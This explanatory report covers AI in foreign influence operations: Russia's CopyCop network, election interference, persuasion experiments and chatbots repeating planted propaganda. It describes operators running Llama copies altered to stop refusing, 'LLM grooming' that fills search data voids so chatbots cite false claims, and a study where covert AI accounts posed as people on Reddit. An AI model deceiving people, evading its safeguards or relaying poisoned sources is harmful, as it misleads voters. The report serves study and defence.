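DC Weekly belonged to the Russian network that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 and the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely created the network's websites. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

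The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that the CopyCop network published more than 19,000 articles a month in early 2024. After Recorded Future exposed the network that May, its operators registered nearly all of 120 new sites within three days and created more than 1,000 fake journalists for them. The sites could publish a rewritten version of a real article within 24 hours. But a month later, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that, apart from one French site, the AI-generated content had received little or no amplification on social media. The company expected stories that people had probably made by hand to matter more.

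The operators had set up at least 300 more sites in 2025 by September. Recorded Future looked closely at 35 of them aimed at the United States. Only six had carried one of the network's own stories or come up on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news.

Yet CopyCop's hoaxes do reach people. They consist of forged documents, fake whistleblowers and invented investigations, and pro-Russian influencers spread them. Recorded Future says they routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and have reached Five in the past. Graphika describes engagement with the network's posts as minimal, but also cites VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, as saying that the operation has achieved very high visibility. Both can be right if thousands of filler articles go unread while a few hoaxes spread widely.

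The network also makes some use of AI in its hoaxes. Recorded Future thinks it probably made a deepfake in which a 16-year-old girl accused Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of sexual abuse. With a deepfake, the operators don't need to find and pay an actor, and they can produce it in whatever language they need. But they still depend on the influencers to reach an audience.

The Clemson study of 11 Zelenskyy stories, *State-sponsored agenda setting*, gives the best idea of what the hoaxes achieve. About 10% of posts about Zelenskyy on X linked him to corruption before a story came out, and about 17% did in the week of its release. The stories themselves soon faded, and posts with their telltale words fell to about 1% of the discussion in the second week. The study measured the campaign as a whole, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

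CopyCop's operators now appear to run their own copies of Llama 3, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, so Dougan no longer needs an account that OpenAI could close. The copies appear to be versions that other people altered to stop the model from refusing requests. The alterations seem to have made the model less reliable. Some of the network's articles include model output about not understanding the instructions, and Dougan said in January 2025 that there were no very good models for promoting Russian news.

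NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has been debunking false claims about the war. In December 2025, *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reported that covert Russian operations had overtaken official state media as the main source of the claims NewsGuard had debunked. It described one of these operations, Storm-1516, as increasingly prolific. The report counts claims rather than readers, so it is evidence of how much the operations produce.

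### Cheap content and small audiences

Graphika found a similar gap between output and audience in most of the nine campaigns it reviewed in November 2025. AI had made them faster and larger, but much of the content was poor, with presenters whose lips didn't match their words and scripts full of grammatical errors. In one network, probably based in China, the operators used AI to disguise articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN but left CGTN's logo on the pictures in some of them. Graphika concluded that the campaigns' ability to reach real people remained limited.

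Two cases fit that conclusion less well. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Graphika discounted these numbers because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. This is reasonable, since operators can buy views, but plenty of real people watch videos without commenting. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that just 13 TikTok accounts belonging to Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that clones the voices of real people, collected 3 million views before TikTok limited them. Some of those viewers may have scrolled past within a second. Even so, cheap AI content does sometimes reach an audience, particularly on platforms that show people videos from accounts they don't follow.

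Graphika's review, like the company reports, covers only campaigns that somebody had caught. The American defence contractor Two Six Technologies tried to avoid this limitation by training a model to find suspicious pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X. Its report, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, describes operators who use AI for pictures and translation and try not to look like bots. Most of them don't seem to have gained an audience. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that the typical account received one like, reply or repost for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russia accounts a year did much better, with tens of thousands of followers and 17 to 22 reactions per post. In 2026, 72% of what those accounts posted was original, compared with 10% across the wider set of fake accounts. Even the best accounts had only modest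 success, though the figures leave out any account good enough to fool the model.

### The 2024 elections

US intelligence agencies saw Russia and Iran use AI to try to influence the 2024 American election. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, reported in *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to write posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China had used it to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but not to try to change the result. An ODNI official called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool" (Connecticut Public, 2024).

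ODNI said the risk would depend on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being caught, build advanced models of their own, and get their content to the right people. CopyCop has since avoided the restrictions by running its own copy of Llama.

The same update described a video, staged by Russian operators, in which a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. It was one of their best-known hoaxes of the campaign, and they chose to film a person although they had AI video tools available.

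*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that a classified review completed in 2025 found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election. US intelligence agencies normally use "interference" for tampering with voter registration, voting or counting, and "influence" for attempts to sway voters. If the review kept to that usage, this finding covers tampering but not whether propaganda changed voters' minds. The agencies' public reports on the 2016 and 2020 elections explicitly did not assess the effect on the outcome.

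Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), in Britain, counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 across the EU and French elections, including fakes with no link to a foreign state. They found no evidence that these meaningfully affected any result. They reached a similar conclusion about the US election in November 2024, but warned that they lacked evidence mostly because there was so little data on how such content affects voters. They also thought that AI fakes had inflamed political debate and amplified other false claims.

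In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 election deepfakes in a database compiled by WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive ones, they estimated that hiring an image editor, a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar without AI would have a modest cost, often no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier had in 2023, that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand.

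This argument is convincing for single hoaxes, and the hit-and-run video supports it. It is weaker for operations that rely on volume. A few hundred dollars is affordable for one video, but not for each of 19,000 articles a month. A database of known deepfakes also leaves out most covert text, such as comments by fake personas, because nobody recognises it as AI. The tools have also improved a great deal since 2024. The 78 cases are good evidence that deepfakes didn't transform that year's elections, but they don't show what a network of convincing personas could do now.

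Romania is the obvious exception to the claim that foreign influence made no difference in 2024. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election that December, after a little-known far-right candidate came first and the authorities raised fears of Russian interference. Declassified intelligence documents described paid influencers and about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts. The annulment was a concrete consequence, but the evidence the authorities published concerned coordination and money much more than generative AI, and it didn't establish how many votes the campaign changed.

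### Official warnings and Chinese plans

Officials have sounded more worried since then, though their figures mostly describe activity. A March 2025 report by the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic arm, examined 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation involving about 38,000 accounts, websites and other channels. It described operators using AI to produce content and run accounts more cheaply. This is evidence that operators use AI, but the number of channels doesn't measure how many people followed them.

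Taiwan's National Security Bureau publishes a yearly count of false or misleading messages that it links to China. It reported about 1.3 million in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and 2.3 million in 2025, and it says that AI helps to produce them. The count grew much more slowly in 2025, even though AI tools had improved a lot, which suggests that AI was not the main cause of the growth. But the years are hard to compare because Taiwan held a presidential election in January 2024, and the totals also depend on how hard the bureau looked. They don't show how many Taiwanese people saw the messages or believed them.

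The strongest evidence of China's ambitions is a set of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with reported links to the state. Researchers at Vanderbilt University described the documents in August 2025. They set out a system that would monitor social media, profile individuals and use AI to write messages tailored to them, which realistic fake personas would deliver. The company had collected material on at least 117 members of the US Congress, and the documents suggested it had already worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy has disputed the researchers' account.

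If the system works as described, it would avoid several weaknesses of older campaigns, including identical posts and a failure to tailor them to their readers. But the documents are partly a company's description of its own product, and contractors exaggerate. Three months after the leak, Graphika said it had not yet seen compelling evidence of such a campaign. The documents therefore show intent, some development and perhaps use, but not that anyone was persuaded.

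Chinese military writings show an earlier interest in using AI for influence operations. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have traced the work of Li Bicheng, a specialist in online opinion with ties to the Chinese military. By 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, he was writing about using AI to generate posts and run false accounts. His work is evidence of what some Chinese researchers wanted, but offers little evidence of what the military has since built.

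### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first national US elections after AI became routine in foreign influence campaigns. In September, administration officials told congressional staff that AI tools had widened the range of foreign actors involved, according to Matishak. They mentioned Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, and other groups with fewer resources. This matches a 2023 prediction by Goldstein and his co-authors that lower costs would bring in new participants. The officials' account is evidence that more groups are using AI, but groups that couldn't previously afford a campaign may still run bad ones.

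Drozdiak reported in October that Russia had been the most aggressive online, with China and Iran also active, but it wasn't clear that any of them was yet directing its newer AI-assisted methods at the midterms. The evidence on Russia soon became firmer. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) described fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and posts that impersonated news outlets. Researchers told NPR that these were familiar Russian tactics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from one likely AI-generated video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico.

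In 2026 the US government told the public less about foreign influence operations than it had in 2024. In 2024 ODNI and other agencies issued public statements about foreign threats, sometimes more than once a week. In 2026 officials told Congress that they would write two more classified reports before the vote and release no further declassified warnings. By then the government had ended much of the work behind the earlier statements. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, and its smaller successor closed in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the government's cybersecurity agency stopped its work on election disinformation at about the same time. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it would wind down its Foreign Malign Influence Center.

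These cuts make it harder to stop an operation. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies before the vote. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that the defences could adapt as fast as the threat was growing.

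Having fewer official investigators also makes it harder to know whether AI is helping these operations. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources, so they can do what outsiders rarely can: connect a fake account to the people who ordered it and sometimes learn what those people thought it had achieved. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) reviews changes in foreign tactics using the available evidence, which came from technology companies and independent monitors. With fewer official investigators, a fall in the number of exposed operations could mean that there were fewer operations or that fewer people were looking for them. Even the review of the 2024 election was still classified in September 2026.

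Early evidence from after the midterms is mostly about Americans. *After the Vote*, published on 24 November by Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, found many rumours about election fraud. They faded after Donald Trump said he was willing to accept the results, and they did not lead to disruption offline. This is reassuring about the election, but it doesn't show whether the Russian campaign worked. Democrats, whom Russian operators had been attacking, won both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted. The attacks clearly didn't prevent that, but individual candidates could still have lost votes because of them, and nobody has published an estimate of how many.

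## What persuasion experiments and chatbot tests show

Investigators of live operations can rarely tell whether anyone changed their mind, but experimenters can because they choose at random who sees a message. The DC Weekly study included one such experiment, which followed an earlier test of articles written by GPT-3.

### Articles written by AI

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. The researchers took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each topic. They gave the model a sentence or two with the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. Then they asked 8,221 American adults how far they agreed with the six main points, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to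 help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Each person read articles on two of the topics, and their answers on the other four served as the control.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two of the 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts edited to read like fluent English | 46.4% |
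| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the human propagandists' articles raised it by 23. With a little human editing, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The last row overstates the AI's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing the survey results, which an operator couldn't do, and the human writers had only one attempt at each topic.

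Both effects are large, probably because few respondents had thought about these claims before. Nobody knows how long the effects would have lasted, since the researchers told respondents at the end that they had been reading propaganda. The experiment shows that a model could already increase a propagandist's output in 2021 by doing most of the writing, with little loss of persuasiveness.

### Conversations with AI

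A chatbot can also answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest test of persuasion by chatbot conversation. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. These points are on a scale, so they can't be compared directly with the share of people who agreed in the GPT-3 experiment.

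GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Personalisation made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the model about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters when it had basic demographic facts about its opponent. Even so, the larger studies give little reason to think that profiling individuals, as GoLaxy's documents proposed, would transform a campaign.

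Size helped more, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. The training that developers do afterwards could matter even more, as two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also raised a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, by generating at least 12 candidate replies each time and sending the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. An operation like CopyCop, which runs its own copies of Llama, could try the same method, but it would need a second model to choose the replies. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured changes of opinion, and few propagandists have such data.

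The most persuasive models made the largest number of checkable claims, and those claims were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The errors seem to have been a side effect, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive.

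Views about candidates are harder to change. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained after a month. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier tests, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects were larger in follow-ups with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, as Scientific American reports, and largest on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. A likely reason is that most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump, while few had about psychedelics. In every country,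 chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts.

These studies mostly compare a chatbot with no persuasion. An operation's planners would want to know whether a chatbot persuades better than the people they could hire instead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with several kinds of people, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did.

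The AI's advantage over champion debaters came from speed and volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. A fake persona on Telegram would need similar limits, because long, instant replies would show that it wasn't human. It would then lose its advantage over champion debaters, but few troll farms employ them. Ordinary people in the study moved opinion by only 4.7 points, about half as much as the coached debaters, so even a slowed-down chatbot could be much more persuasive than an unmotivated contractor.

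Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. An operation whose followers already agree with it may therefore get some of them to act even if it changes few minds, although signing a petition takes very little effort.

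### Winning attention outside a survey

All of these experiments used paid participants. An influence operation has to win people's attention first, and platforms may remove its accounts while it tries. Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to testing covert AI persuasion on a real platform. From late 2024 they secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under false identities such as a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the AI changed users' minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. After an outcry over the deception, the researchers decided not to publish. The reported effect is large, but people on that forum have asked to be persuaded, and acknowledging a good argument doesn't prove a lasting change of mind.

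The number of people an article persuades depends partly on how many read it. For example, the Russian network that targeted Armenia's election had about 9,600 followers on its Facebook Pages. If all of them read an article with the 19-point effect found in the GPT-3 experiment, about 1,830 more of them would agree with its claim just after reading.

Now suppose half the followers are fake or can't vote in Armenia, which leaves about 920. People also pay less attention outside a survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would survive if people saw the message as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The median guess was 14%, which would leave about 130 people. If 40% of that effect lasted a month, roughly as it did after conversations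 with GPT-4o, about 50 people would still agree because of the article.

The figure of 50 depends on the assumptions, and a follower who reads fifty articles may shift more than one who reads a single article. But the same calculation for the original human-written propaganda gives about 60 people, so in this example AI doesn't increase the effect on each reader. It could help only by supplying more articles, or by making possible a network that its operators couldn't otherwise have afforded.

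Chen and colleagues also estimated what it costs to persuade one person. In their surveys, chatbots persuaded about as well as a video or a campaign advertisement. To measure the cost of starting a conversation, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. They assumed that one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect, which put the cost at $74 per person persuaded. Recruiting people through a paid survey site lowered the estimate to $48. They estimated $100 for conventional video advertising.

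That makes chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that video advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest guess any of their experts gave, while chatbots keep all of it. If advertisements keep 14%, the median guess, their cost falls to about $7 per person, far below the chatbot's. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot and conclude that conventional advertising is much easier to scale.

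Their advertising suggests why. In the version that paid people $1 to chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement had a conversation of at least two messages, just under 1%. American political campaigns that use AI to text voters seem to get a similar response rate. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes a group that messaged more than a million people before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election and got more than 10,000 conversations. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports another firm's claim that 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If one in 20 of the Wisconsin conversations had a lasting effect, the campaign would have persuaded about 500 people, which could matter in a very close race. These campaigns could also contact voters openly, while a foreign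 operation has to hide who it is.

### OpenAI's decision on persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four risks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. In 2024 it rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion, the highest level at which the policy then allowed release. Chen and colleagues criticised the rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which is a poor guide to whether messages change minds.

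In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said persuasion didn't fit the framework, which was for severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with the rest through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence operations. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and democracy, said it ignored groups for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and people in authoritarian states.

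Later evidence supports both sides. Chatbots now beat champion debaters, as Etzioni might have expected, but most of the effect fades and it is hard to get people's attention, so harm on the scale OpenAI defined looks unlikely. The stronger objection is that the old policy required OpenAI to test a model's persuasiveness before releasing it, whereas its investigators can find an influence operation only after it has started.

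OpenAI's rules also don't apply to other developers. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or made the claim harmless in 91.0% of its responses, but Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, did so in only 9.3%.

### Chatbots as a route to audiences

Chatbots could also help an operation reach more people, which is its main problem. Millions of people already ask chatbots about the news, and an operation can reach some of them if its claims turn up in the answers. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of propaganda so that chatbots will repeat it. A chatbot can pick up the material slowly, if it ends up in the data that developers use to train a model, or within hours, if the chatbot searches the web before answering.

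The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Quelle and colleagues estimate that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about 33% of the 450 responses, and 56 responses linked to the network's articles.

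Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result later that year. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, they reported that four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of 416 responses and linked to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable. The links appeared mainly on narrow subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They blamed these gaps, called data voids, for leaving chatbots with only the propaganda to find. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test by the firm CASM Technology, in which chatbots cited false claims in about one in six of 3,000 queries.

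The choice of prompts probably explains much of this spread. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 5% of answers to neutral questions and 60% of answers to people who ask for propaganda. A test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of about 33%, while a test in which a tenth of the prompts asked for propaganda would give about 11%. The choice of claims matters too, because a test built around obscure hoaxes will hit more data voids than one about the war in general. NewsGuard's figure is a reasonable warning about how chatbots behave under pressure, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get Russian propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues' figure is probably closer to that rate.

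Grooming and data voids can overlap, because a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, describes an attempt to do this before the American midterms, using fake local news sites that covered at least 14 states under names such as "Wolverine State Report". The sites repeated sentences saying that a candidate was the stronger choice on housing or taxes hundreds of times, which made them unappealing to human readers, and their settings expressly let in the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. The security firm VisionHeight, which found the sites, confirmed that the AI search engine Perplexity had cited one as its first source. VisionHeight did not say who was behind the sites, so the operation may not be foreign. Local races suit this method because few other pages discuss them.

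The most prominent case is the video that falsely accused James Talarico of sexual abuse. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. More than 850,000 people saw it on X in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it.

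The chatbots probably found the story so quickly through web search, since retraining a model takes much longer than a night. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this a data void, because no authoritative rebuttal existed yet, and says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. There isn't enough evidence for the Council's further claim that the chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, because nobody has published how many people asked them about it. The chatbots gave these answers when NewsGuard asked whether Talarico had faced such an accusation, and a voter would be unlikely to ask that without having heard the rumour. The chatbots are therefore more likely to have confirmed the story for people who doubted it than to have spread it to people who had never heard it.
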